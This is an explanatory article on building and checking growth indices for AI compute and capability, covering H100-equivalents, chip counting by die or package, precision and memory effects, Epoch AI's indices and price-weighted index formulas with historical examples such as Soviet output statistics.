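# Building and checking indices of growth in AI compute and capability: units, base periods and double counting

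## What growth indices measure and how to read them

An index combines many unlike quantities into one number so that people can follow their overall change over time. A consumer price index does this for the prices of bread, rent and train tickets. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) build two main kinds of index. One adds up the computing power of different chips, and the other merges AI models' scores on different tests into a single scale of ability. Most readers encounter the results as growth rates.

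Such rates can differ and still be correct. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that compiles public data on AI chips and models, reported that the world's AI computing capacity had doubled every 7 months since 2022. In October it reported that new capacity had been doubling every 9 months since 2024. Both statements are true, but only the January trend includes the sales surge of 2023. To interpret a doubling time for AI compute, readers need to know what the analysts counted, in what unit and between which dates.

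### Chips, operations and tests

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed to do a very large number of simple calculations at once. Well-known families include Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Engineers rate a chip in operations per second, where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. The published rate is a theoretical peak, and performance in use can differ considerably from it. The rate also depends on how many bits the chip uses to represent each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles the speed, so rates are hard to compare unless they specify the number of bits, such as 8-bit or 16-bit.

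In AI, "compute" means computing power, expressed as either a rate or an amount. The rate is how many operations a set of chips can do each second, as in the capacity of a data center. The amount is how many operations one job used, such as the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI estimates for training the model Grok 4. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests.

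A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI models. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. A test that is too hard doesn't separate them either, because even the best models get nearly everything wrong. In Epoch AI's data, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, which consists of competition problems. Neither score is much help in judging how far GPT-4 was from the other strong models of its day. Researchers combine benchmarks mainly so that they can compare models over longer periods.

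### Components, weights, stocks and flows

The quantities that go into an index are its components, and the weight of a component is how much it counts. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that in the first quarter of 2025 Nvidia sold 362,000 H20s, a chip it had cut down for the Chinese market, and 329,000 H100s and H200s, its full-strength chips of that generation. The H20s outnumber the others in a plain count of chips. But Epoch AI expresses capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100 chips with the same peak rate of 8-bit operations. An H20 then has a weight of about 0.15, so all 362,000 of them come to only 54,000 H100e.

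Those weights come from spec sheets. Many economic indices use prices instead, which requires choosing a base period, the period whose prices or importance set the weights. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales gives an estimated average price for an H100 or H200 of about $30,700 in 2023 and $25,600 in 2025. If an analyst weighted AI chips by price, each of these chips would therefore have about a sixth less weight, in dollars, with 2025 as the base period than with 2023. The start date is the first date of a trend, such as 2022 and 2024 in Epoch AI's two statements. Moving it changes which observations enter the calculation, but not the weights.

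A stock is the amount that exists at a given moment, and a flow is the amount added over a period. The total of more than 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* is a stock, while sales in a quarter are a flow. A stock can rise even as the flow falls. Estimated quarterly sales of H100s and H200s fell from about 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later, while the cumulative number sold rose from 2.9 million to 4.3 million.

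Even careful writers confuse total computing capacity with the capacity sold in each period. Epoch AI wrote in January of "total available computing capacity", but its analysts had fitted the 7-month trend to the compute sold in each quarter. The mistake does little harm while sales grow at a steady rate, because the running total eventually grows at the same rate. After a slowdown, the total grows faster than sales for a while. The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives an example from Epoch AI's estimates of capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long chains of steps. The capacity of all chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while the capacity sold within the quarter was 3.3 times that of a year earlier.

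In the newspaper article *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues project that the number of AI chips in the world's data centers will double roughly every nine months, from about 20 million to about 200 million by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's nine-month doubling time is for the computing capacity added each quarter, so the article seems to have applied a growth rate for a flow of capacity to a stock of chips. Chip counts grow more slowly than capacity because newer chips are more powerful. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the computing power of those shipments doubled. Unless the reporters had a separate projection of chip numbers, 200 million is probably too high.

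### Growth factors and doubling times

The growth factor, written g, is the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. A factor of 2.5 means an increase of 150%, not 250%. At a steady rate the quantity after t years is its starting value times g to the power t. Setting that power equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 12 × ln 2 is about 8.32. For g = 3.3, ln g is 1.194, so the doubling time is 8.32 / 1.194, or 7.0 months. The table adds two more trends, the October one and an older one for which Epoch AI tracked only Nvidia's chips.

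| What Epoch AI followed | Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute sold per quarter, since 2022 | 3.3 | 7.0 months | 36-fold |
| AI compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 | 9.1 months | 16-fold |
| Total computing power of Nvidia chips, since 2019 | 2.3 | 10.0 months | 12-fold |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. The doubling times in the first two rows differ by two months, and after three years the projections differ by a factor of more than two. The uncertainty is similar in size to that two-month difference. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate of 3.3 times a year is 2.7 to 4.1, which corresponds to doubling times of 8.4 to 5.9 months.

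Equal doubling times can also describe different things. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest single AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That matches the January figure for worldwide sales, but one could change without the other if, for example, companies spread the same number of chips over more sites.

### Compute, effective compute and capability

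Compute is an input measured in physical units. Zero means no chips or no operations, and ratios stay the same when the scale changes. For example, a site with twice the H100e of another also has twice its peak 8-bit operations per second. It therefore makes sense to say that one site has twice as much compute as another, or to give a doubling time for compute. Measured growth still depends on the unit. For the same group of chips, growth over a year was 4.6-fold in capacity for agentic inference but only 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations.

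Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by a factor for how much more efficiently algorithms now use it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls around sixfold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ operations achieves what would have taken 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year earlier. "Twice as much effective compute" is a legitimate statement but a partly hypothetical one, because it refers to the computation that older methods would have needed for the same result.

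The reliability of that conversion is open to dispute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run and on the older method chosen for comparison. Two innovations whose benefit grows with scale made up 88% of the gains it extrapolates, measured in logarithms. A conversion factor estimated on the largest models may therefore be quite wrong for small ones. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that without a fixed anchor in physical resources such as time and power, engineers can redefine compute to include each efficiency gain, making improvements impossible to distinguish from relabeling.

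A model's capability has no natural unit. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale that Epoch AI estimates from scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale's zero and unit by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score is relative to these two anchor models.

Ratios of scores are not meaningful, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, and dividing by GPT-5's 150 suggests a gain of 11%. Had Epoch AI set its anchors at 0 and 100, the same test results would have given GPT-5 a score of 100 and GPT-6 Astra 180, a gain of 80%. Comparisons between differences are more reliable. The step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is 0.8 times the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 on both scales (16 points against 20 on the published scale, and 80 against 100 on the alternative).

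It is meaningless to say that one model has twice the ECI score of another, and the ECI has no doubling time, so its growth should be given in points per year. Epoch AI reported that the best scores rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) came out in September 2024, against 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Each rate depends on the anchors, but the ratio between them does not, so it is fair to say that the first is 2.3 times as fast as the second.

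Epoch AI intends equal steps on the scale to be equally impressive, so that going from 100 to 110 counts for as much as going from 140 to 150. That equality comes from the statistical model behind the index and need not hold on other measures. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR, which measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take people. If this relationship held across the whole range, a steady rise in points would correspond to an exponential rise in task length, and the 20 points between the anchor models would mean four doublings, or tasks 16 times as long.

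### The builder's tasks and the live indices

Anyone who builds a growth index of this kind has to work through roughly the following tasks, in this order:

1. Choose a unit into which every chip converts.
2. Set the weights and, where prices or importance determine them, the base period.
3. Decide how to treat chips that owners retire, repair or reuse. Epoch AI makes no explicit correction for retirements.
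4. Prevent double counting, which means adding the same chip, computation, test or gain to a total more than once. A single chip can turn up in its designer's sales, its owner's holdings, a customer's rented capacity and a data center's inventory.
5. Check the total against evidence that played no part in building it, a step called validation.
6. Choose a start date and fit the growth rate.
7. For effective compute, estimate the efficiency factor without crediting one gain to both hardware and algorithms.
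8. For capability, combine the benchmarks into one scale, fix the anchors, and look for distortions such as models tuned to the tests.
9. Validate the capability scale too, by asking whether it predicts anything outside the benchmarks.

The main live cases are these:

- AI chip sales, Epoch AI's estimates of the flagship chips that Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia have sold.
- The Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2026 to compare chips by memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as operations per second.
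- AI chip imports, listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which uses customs records to estimate each country's share of compute.
- Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a site-by-site count covering 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI compute.
- Estimates of algorithmic efficiency, such as the sixfold yearly figure from Ho and colleagues, which turn compute into effective compute.
- The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

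## Putting different chips into one unit

Adding up different makes of chip requires converting them to a common unit. Epoch AI uses the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in late 2022 and kept as its flagship AI chip for the next two years. The conversion is a single division, but it is hard to choose the right numbers for it, and some AI work depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

### Calculating H100-equivalents

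Epoch AI uses the chips' ratings for dense 8-bit operations:

H100e = number of chips × (one chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second / 1,979 trillion)

Nvidia rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion dense operations per second, and each H100 counts as exactly 1 H100-equivalent (H100e). "Dense" means that the rating assumes no shortcuts for multiplications by zero. Amazon rates its Trainium2 chip at 1,299 trillion, so each one counts as about 0.66 H100e (1,299 / 1,979). *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives the same ratio as 1.5 Trainium2 chips to one H100e. By its estimate, two large data centers that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic would hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips by January 2026, or roughly 850,000 H100e. Google's TPU v7 can do about 4,614 trillion operations per second, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100e.

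For chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI divides the chip's 16-bit rating by the H100's 8-bit rating. A chip rated at 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second then counts as 0.20 H100e, whereas dividing by the H100's 16-bit rating of 989 trillion would give 0.40. The lower figure is right for 8-bit work, which the chip has to do at its 16-bit speed, but it undervalues the chip by half for work that needs 16 bits.

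Missing specifications can matter just as much. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a 16-bit rating of 780 to 800 trillion operations per second, but You et al. found no published 8-bit rating. They assumed it was twice the 16-bit rating, as it is for Huawei's earlier 910B, which makes a 910C worth about 0.8 H100e. Using the 16-bit rating instead would make it worth 0.4. They estimate about 600,000 of these chips for 2025, or 460,000 H100e, and half of that capacity depends on the assumption.

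### What counts as one chip

The first term in the formula, the number of chips, is ambiguous because "chip" can mean a die or a package. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer, and a package is the finished part that goes into a server. An H100 package, from the Hopper generation, contains one processor die. Packages in the next generation, Blackwell, each contain two.

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, leaving out China. Epoch AI points out that the Blackwell figure counts dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million packages. At face value Nvidia had sold 50% more Blackwells than Hoppers, but in packages it had sold 25% fewer. (Epoch AI uses the corrected number to check its own sales estimates.)

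Counting dies as GPUs can also inflate totals in H100e, because the usual Blackwell rating of about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2.5 H100e, is for a whole package of two dies. Three million packages at 2.5 each make 7.5 million H100e. Counting them as six million "GPUs" at 2.5 each gives 15 million, twice the correct total. Counting dies works if the rating is also per die, since six million at 1.25 each make 7.5 million.

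Changing the counting unit between chip generations also creates false growth. Suppose a company buys 100,000 Hopper packages one year and 100,000 Blackwell packages the next. Its purchases rise 2.5-fold in H100e, a doubling time of 9.1 months. An analyst who counts dies in the second year but still applies the per-package rating will report a fivefold rise and a doubling time of 5.2 months. If the company buys only Blackwells again in the third year, the growth rate from the second year to the third will be correct, although both totals will be twice what they should be. The error therefore looks like a one-year surge and is easily mistaken for a real jump in demand.

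Product names cause a similar problem. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" combines two Blackwell GPU packages with a general-purpose processor, but analysts also use "GB200" for each of the two GPUs. A standard rack holds 36 superchips, which contain 72 GPU packages and 144 GPU dies. A reported order for 10,000 GB200s could therefore be for 10,000 GPU packages or 20,000. If the report gives a price, readers may be able to tell which is meant. Epoch AI cites HSBC analysts' estimates of $60,000 to $70,000 per superchip, or $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU.

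### Sparse ratings and shorter numbers

Chip makers often publish several ratings for the same chip. Nvidia's AI chips released since 2020 can skip some multiplications when two out of every four values in a model are zero, which doubles their rated speed. Developers rarely run large models in that form, so the "sparse" rating is usually a poor guide to the work a chip will do. An analyst who mistakenly put the H100's sparse 8-bit rating of 3,958 trillion operations per second into the H100e formula would count every H100 as two.

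A chip's rating also rises when it works with shorter numbers, so Baseten's *Hardware*, a handbook from a company that hosts AI models, advises buyers to compare chips only at identical precision. Marketing comparisons between generations don't always do this, which can change the result greatly. The table compares one Blackwell GPU in a GB200 rack with one H100. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) provides the starting figure, a dense 4-bit rating of 720,000 trillion operations per second for the rack, or 10,000 trillion for each of its 72 GPUs.

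| What the analyst compares | Blackwell (trillion per second) | H100 (trillion per second) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse 4-bit with dense 16-bit | 20,000 | 989 | 20-fold |
| Dense 4-bit with dense 16-bit | 10,000 | 989 | 10-fold |
| Dense 8-bit with dense 8-bit | 5,000 | 1,979 | 2.5-fold |
| Dense 8-bit with dense 8-bit, per die | 2,500 | 1,979 | 1.3-fold |

The 20-fold gain in the first row breaks down into a factor of 2 for sparsity, 4 for shorter numbers, 2 for the second die and about 1.26 for everything else.

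Shorter numbers bring gains when a model works well with them, but often only part of the work can use them. In its model of inference, Epoch AI applies the 4-bit speed to calculations with the AI model's parameters (its internal numbers) and the 8-bit speed to attention, the step that relates each piece of text to what came before. The chip's rated speed is twice as high at 4 bits as at 8. But if the two parts take equal time at 8 bits, moving one of them to 4 bits cuts the total time by a quarter, so the chip does only 1.33 times as much work in the same time.

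H100e avoids most of this inflation because it stays with 8-bit operations, but it leaves out 4-bit speed even where developers use it. A series that always uses each chip's fastest format has the opposite fault, because it jumps with every new format. An older Epoch AI hardware study estimated, from limited data, that 16-bit arithmetic on specialized circuits was about ten times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. Analysts can count such a gain twice if they also treat the switch to shorter numbers as an improvement in algorithms.

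### Memory and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within US export limits on computing power. It began shipping the chip to China in February 2024, and the US government blocked further sales in April 2025. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second but left it with fast memory. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read data from memory, is 4.0 terabytes per second. GMI Cloud, a company that rents out chips, lists 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100 and 4.8 for the H200, an upgrade of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed.

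| Relative to one H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Memory capacity | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The 362,000 H20s sold in the first quarter of 2025 came to only 54,000 H100e, but by memory bandwidth they are equivalent to about 432,000 H100s. That is more bandwidth than the 329,000 H100s and H200s sold in the same quarter had, unless over 70% of those were H200s. Nobody outside Nvidia knows the split, because Nvidia never published it and Epoch AI groups the two chips together. The grouping doesn't affect their total in H100e, but in a unit based on bandwidth it could make that total wrong by as much as 43%.

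Prices suggest that buyers valued the H20 at more than 0.15 of an H100. Epoch AI estimates that an H20 cost about $12,200 in 2024, compared with $28,200 for an H100 or H200, so H20 buyers paid almost three times as much per H100e. This is weak evidence because Chinese companies could not legally buy the better chips, and some of what they paid may reflect the lack of an alternative.

The H20's memory matters because of how language models generate text. A model first reads the prompt, and can process all of its tokens (words or parts of words) in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. The model then generates new tokens one at a time. For each one, the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory again, along with a stored record of the text so far, known as the cache. The chip does relatively little arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches, so the circuits are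 idle much of the time.

Epoch AI worked this through for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack can read 576 terabytes per second, so reading them once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. Calculation and data transfer can overlap, so the total time is roughly whichever of the two is longer. For B users at once, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the times in milliseconds are approximately:

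calculation = 1.5 × B

data transfer = 869 + 0.5 × B

The 869 milliseconds are spent reading the parameters a thousand times, which is shared by all users, and the 0.5 is mostly the time spent reading each user's cache. With 100 users, calculation takes 150 milliseconds and data transfer takes 919. Doubling the chips' bandwidth would therefore halve the time to finish, whereas doubling their arithmetic speed wouldn't reduce it. Calculation becomes the limit only above about 870 users. Operators can't simply add users until they reach that number, because each user's text arrives more slowly as the group grows.

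The limit depends on the kind of request. When prompts are 25,000 tokens long and the chips read each one from scratch, calculation becomes the limit at about 130 users, because the arithmetic for reading a prompt grows faster than its length. But an AI agent working through a long task sends nearly the same text at every step, so the operator can keep the cache from the previous step. That removes most of the arithmetic for reading, but the chips must still fetch the whole cache for every token they write.

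An H20 is therefore a poor chip for training or for reading long new prompts but a good one for generating text, so no single weight can be right for both. The choice of weight also affects long-run growth rates. Epoch AI's older hardware study found that chips' computing performance doubled every 2.3 years and their memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Over a decade, that is a 20-fold gain in computing performance and a fivefold gain in bandwidth. More recently, the world's total memory bandwidth has grown faster than its total compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI put growth at 4.1-fold a year for memory bandwidth and 3.4-fold for compute. A unit based on operations therefore overstated the growth of memory-limited capacity in the older data and probably understates it now.

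### Peak ratings and delivered work

All the figures so far are theoretical peaks. To see how far real systems fall short, Epoch AI compared its model of inference with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, an earlier version of the same LLM. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, though the second figure also includes the effect of communication delays between chips. These corrections lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

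H100e can misrank chips because they fall short of their peak ratings by different proportions. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an article from a venture capital firm, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis measured 941 tokens per second from a Blackwell B200 in a standard eight-GPU server. The same silicon produced 4,130 in a rack that links 72 GPUs with fast connections. Nvidia's peak ratings for the two versions differ by only about 10%.

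Software can matter even more. According to Wing, AMD's MI355X chip served one model at 192 tokens per second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program. The 19-fold gain mostly reflects how badly the software suited the chip in February, but an index of delivered work would have recorded it as growth in capacity, although the chips had not changed. This is a good reason to keep a unit based on specifications for measuring how much hardware exists.

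Chips can also be compared by their measured performance. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs many AI agents on a system at once and reports the tokens processed per chip, per megawatt and per dollar of hourly rent. Its *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* includes cached prompt tokens in the total, so a system that reuses a lot of text can score highly with little calculation. The results cover only the chips and software that the company has tested, which makes it hard to build a long historical series from them.

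Measuring chips by memory bandwidth instead of operations would also give some of them the wrong weight. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Groq's chips, which hold their data in memory built into the processor. Analysts usually count separate high-bandwidth memory, which these chips lack, so the chips would get a weight of zero even though they can move 150 terabytes per second, many times the rate of a B200.

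### The Inference Performance Index

Epoch AI compares different chips by modelling a whole task. On 9 November 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index (IPI), which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. Each request comes with 262,000 tokens of text already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*. The inputs are a chip's computing speed, memory capacity, memory bandwidth, speed of links to other chips, and support for low-precision arithmetic. How much each input counts depends on the assumed task.

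Memory matters a great deal because the cached text is long. Epoch AI's figures imply that a cache of 262,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6 would occupy about 8.6 gigabytes. Even if the model itself took up no room, an H100, with 80 gigabytes, could hold only nine such caches. A GPU in a rack of GB300s, the upgraded Blackwell version, has nearly 290 gigabytes and could hold 33. The links between chips also matter because, as SemiAnalysis explains, operators have to move cached text between machines or send each conversation back to the machine that already holds its cache.

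By this index, a GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200. But it has only twice the memory capacity, about two-thirds more bandwidth and roughly 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed. The rest must come from faster links, 4-bit arithmetic and the way all these gains combine. The links could plausibly have a large effect, since in the B200 measurement the larger rack alone raised output 4.4-fold, though on a different model.

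On 18 November, Li applied the index to all the AI chips sold to date in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. By this measure, agentic capacity grew 4.6-fold while peak 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e could do about 77% more agentic work than a year before. Blackwell chips account for most of the difference. By mid-2026 they made up 50% of the world's peak 8-bit capacity but 73% of its agentic inference capacity, so one H100e of Blackwell counted for 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as one H100e of other chips.

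The 90% range for the 4.6-fold figure is 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies sold. The choice of task could matter more. Epoch AI's May model had chips read every prompt from scratch, and inference capacity grew at about the same rate as compute, even for prompts of 128,000 tokens. In the November figures, it grew much faster than compute. The two analyses cover different periods and differ in other ways, but the cached text probably accounts for much of the gap.

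The index also leaves out how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the newer model Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output. If every chip fell short by half, the growth rate would not change. But software for older chips has had longer to improve, so those chips may come closer to their predicted output. If an H200 reached 80% of its predicted output, the GB300's advantage would shrink from eightfold to fivefold, and growth over the year would be well below 4.6-fold.

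Epoch AI expects agentic capacity to grow more slowly in any case, because the step from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large. By the same index, each GPU in Nvidia's next platform, the Vera Rubin VR200, has about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300 GPU.

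## Choosing weights and a base period

H100e weights each chip by its rating, which doesn't change. Economists who add up unlike goods rarely have such a rating, so they weight each good by its price. Anyone measuring the growth of AI services would probably have to do the same, because an hour of transcription and an answer to a legal question have no physical unit in common. But prices change, and measured growth can differ several-fold depending on which year's prices the analyst uses.

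### Four price-weighted indices

In the formulas below, p is a price, q is a quantity, 0 marks the earlier period and 1 the later one. The sign Σ means a sum over all components. A Laspeyres quantity index values the quantities of both periods at the earlier prices:

Laspeyres = Σ p₀q₁ / Σ p₀q₀

A Paasche index values the same quantities at the later prices:

Paasche = Σ p₁q₁ / Σ p₁q₀

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two:

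Fisher = √(Laspeyres × Paasche)

Suppose a company sells an old service and a new one. Sales of the old service rise from 100 units to 110 at a constant price of 1. Sales of the new one rise from 1 unit to 100 while its price falls from 10 to 0.5.

Laspeyres = (110 × 1 + 100 × 10) / (100 × 1 + 1 × 10) = 1,110 / 110 = 10.1

Paasche = (110 × 1 + 100 × 0.5) / (100 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = 160 / 100.5 = 1.6

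Fisher = √(10.09 × 1.59) = 4.0

The same sales have grown tenfold, fourfold or by 60%, depending on the prices used as weights. A unit of the new service counts for ten units of the old one at the early prices but only half a unit at the late prices.

A chained index updates the weights as it goes along. The analyst calculates growth between each pair of neighbouring periods, using only the prices of those two periods, and multiplies the results. According to the glossary of *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity* (2018), each link can be a Laspeyres index, a Fisher index or another formula. With Fisher links, written F, growth from period 0 to period n is:

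Chained Fisher = F(0 to 1) × F(1 to 2) × … × F(n−1 to n)

To chain the example, we need a middle period. Suppose that in this period the company sold 105 units of the old service, still at a price of 1, and 10 units of the new one at a price of 2.

| Formula | First to middle | Middle to last | Chained growth | Growth without the middle period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres | 1.86 | 2.48 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
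| Paasche | 1.23 | 1.45 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Fisher | 1.51 | 1.90 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

Adding one period cuts the ratio of Laspeyres to Paasche growth from 6.3 to 2.6. It also lowers the Fisher figure from 4.0 to 2.9, because 90 of the 99 extra units of the new service came after its price had dropped to 2.

### The Gerschenkron effect

In the example, early prices exaggerate growth because the service that became cheaper also grew fastest. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who found it in 1951 while comparing Soviet and American machinery output. Dikhanov (1999), in *A Critique of CIA Estimates of Soviet Performance from the Gerschenkron Perspective*, compares Gerschenkron's American figures with two later cases. "Producers' durable equipment" means machinery and other lasting equipment that businesses buy.

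| US output | At the early year's prices | At the late year's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery, 1899–1939 (1899 = 100) | 1,542, or 7.1% a year | 198, or 1.7% a year |
| Producers' durable equipment, 1959–87 | 26.1% a year | 4.7% a year |
| Manufacturing, 1977–87 | 4.7% a year | 1.6% a year |

Compounded over 28 years, the equipment figures amount to a 660-fold rise at 1959 prices and a 3.6-fold rise at 1987 prices.

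The size of the effect depends on how much relative prices and quantities change, and on how closely the two changes go together:

Paasche / Laspeyres = 1 + r × v(p) × v(q)

Here v(p) measures how unevenly prices changed across the components (the standard deviation of the price changes divided by their mean), v(q) does the same for quantities, and r is the correlation between the price and quantity changes. All three statistics weight each component by its share of first-period spending. In the example r is −1, v(p) is 0.299 and v(q) is 2.818, so the Paasche index is 0.16 times the Laspeyres. If every price fell by 90%, v(p) would be zero and the two indices would agree. For AI services, the indices therefore diverge when some services get cheaper much faster than others and customers switch to them, not just because AI is getting cheaper.

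Dikhanov overstates the case in saying that early prices always give the higher growth rate. They do so only when r is negative, as it normally is when better technology lowers prices and buyers respond. When demand drives the growth, prices and quantities can rise together. In *BEA's Chain Indexes, Time Series, and Measures of Long-Term Economic Growth*, Landefeld and Parker give the example of American military spending around the Korean War, where weighting by the later, higher prices of what the government bought made growth look faster. A chip shortage that pushed up the price of the fastest-growing chips could have the same effect.

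### How computers distorted US growth

Dikhanov derived the 26.1% figure from two others. Spending on equipment grew by 9.0% a year, and a price index with 1987 weights fell by 13.6% a year. Dividing 1.090 by 0.864 gives 1.26. The division works because a Laspeyres quantity index multiplied by a Paasche price index always equals the change in spending. So the 26.1% depends on a very steep fall in the prices of some goods, which Dikhanov does not identify.

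Computers are the most likely cause. Whelan's *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000) explains that in the mid-1980s the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's output statistics, began to adjust computer prices for quality. It used the hedonic method, which estimates how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory. A machine that is twice as fast at the same price then counts as a large price cut. Steindel's *Chain-weighting* reports that the price index for office, computing and accounting machinery fell by an average of 11.0% a year between 1985 and 1995, while real spending on it rose by 20.9% a year. These machines are part of producers' durable equipment, but most of that decade came after Dikhanov's period, so the figures don't establish how much of the 26.1% was due to computers. Even a product that made up only 1% of equipment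 spending in 1959 could have produced the 660-fold rise on its own if it had grown by 49% a year.

The distortion extended to the whole economy. Whelan calculated real US growth in 1998 with four different base years:

| Base year for prices | US growth in 1998 |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 4.5% |
| 1990 | 6.5% |
| 1980 | 18.8% |
| 1970 | 37.4% |

An old base period can also make steady growth look like acceleration. For example, an index might have one component that starts with 90% of the weight and grows by 10% a year, and another that starts with 10% and doubles every year. With fixed prices, the total grows by 19% in the first year and by 72% in the sixth because the faster-growing component comes to dominate it, although neither component has sped up. An index of AI services at 2023 prices would probably accelerate in this way, and readers could easily mistake this for a change in the pace of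 AI progress.

### The Soviet production series

Weighting by early prices was only one of several faults in the official Soviet index of industrial output. The index rose more than 11-fold between 1928 and 1950, while mainstream Western estimates ranged from 3- to 7-fold (Harrison 2000, *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*). The leading Western specialists did not think that Soviet statisticians had invented the numbers, so they looked for a method that would have exaggerated growth.

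Soviet statisticians valued output at 1926/27 prices until 1950, during a period of very rapid industrialization, so the Gerschenkron effect was large. They also left small industry out of the base-year figures, and small industry later declined. Suppose village cobblers make 60 pairs of shoes and a factory makes 40, and some years later the factory makes all 100. Anyone who counts only the factory will report a 2.5-fold rise in shoe production. A chip index that covers only the flagship products of a few designers has the same weakness if AI developers move work to those products from chips it leaves out.

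The official total also added up the gross output of every enterprise. The CIA's *Comparing Planned and Actual Growth of Industrial Output in Centrally Planned Economies* (1980) gives the example of coking coal, which was counted once as coal and again as part of the value of steel. If another factory used the steel, the coal was counted a third time. This inflates the level of output, but it affects growth only if the amount of double counting changes. In the Soviet Union it probably rose. Cement plants, for instance, at first shipped most of their cement straight to builders but later sent much of it to precast concrete factories, whose output included the value of the cement. The CIA still regarded double counting as a secondary problem. It cited a study of several Western countries in which using gross output added only 0.1 percentage points a year to industrial growth, although it suspected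 that the Soviet figure was higher.

The CIA considered hidden inflation more serious. A product introduced in 1932 had no 1926/27 price, so in the early years officials typically used its price when mass production began, or its average price over the first three months. That price included the high costs of early production and several years of general inflation. Suppose an old machine cost 100 rubles in 1926/27 and inflation has since raised its price to 200. A new machine comes out at 300 rubles and soon falls to 200 as the factory learns to make it. The two now sell for the same price, but the official series still counts the old one as 100 and the new one as 300. A factory that switches to making the same number of new machines triples its recorded output. Managers had good reason to switch, because planners set their targets in these prices.

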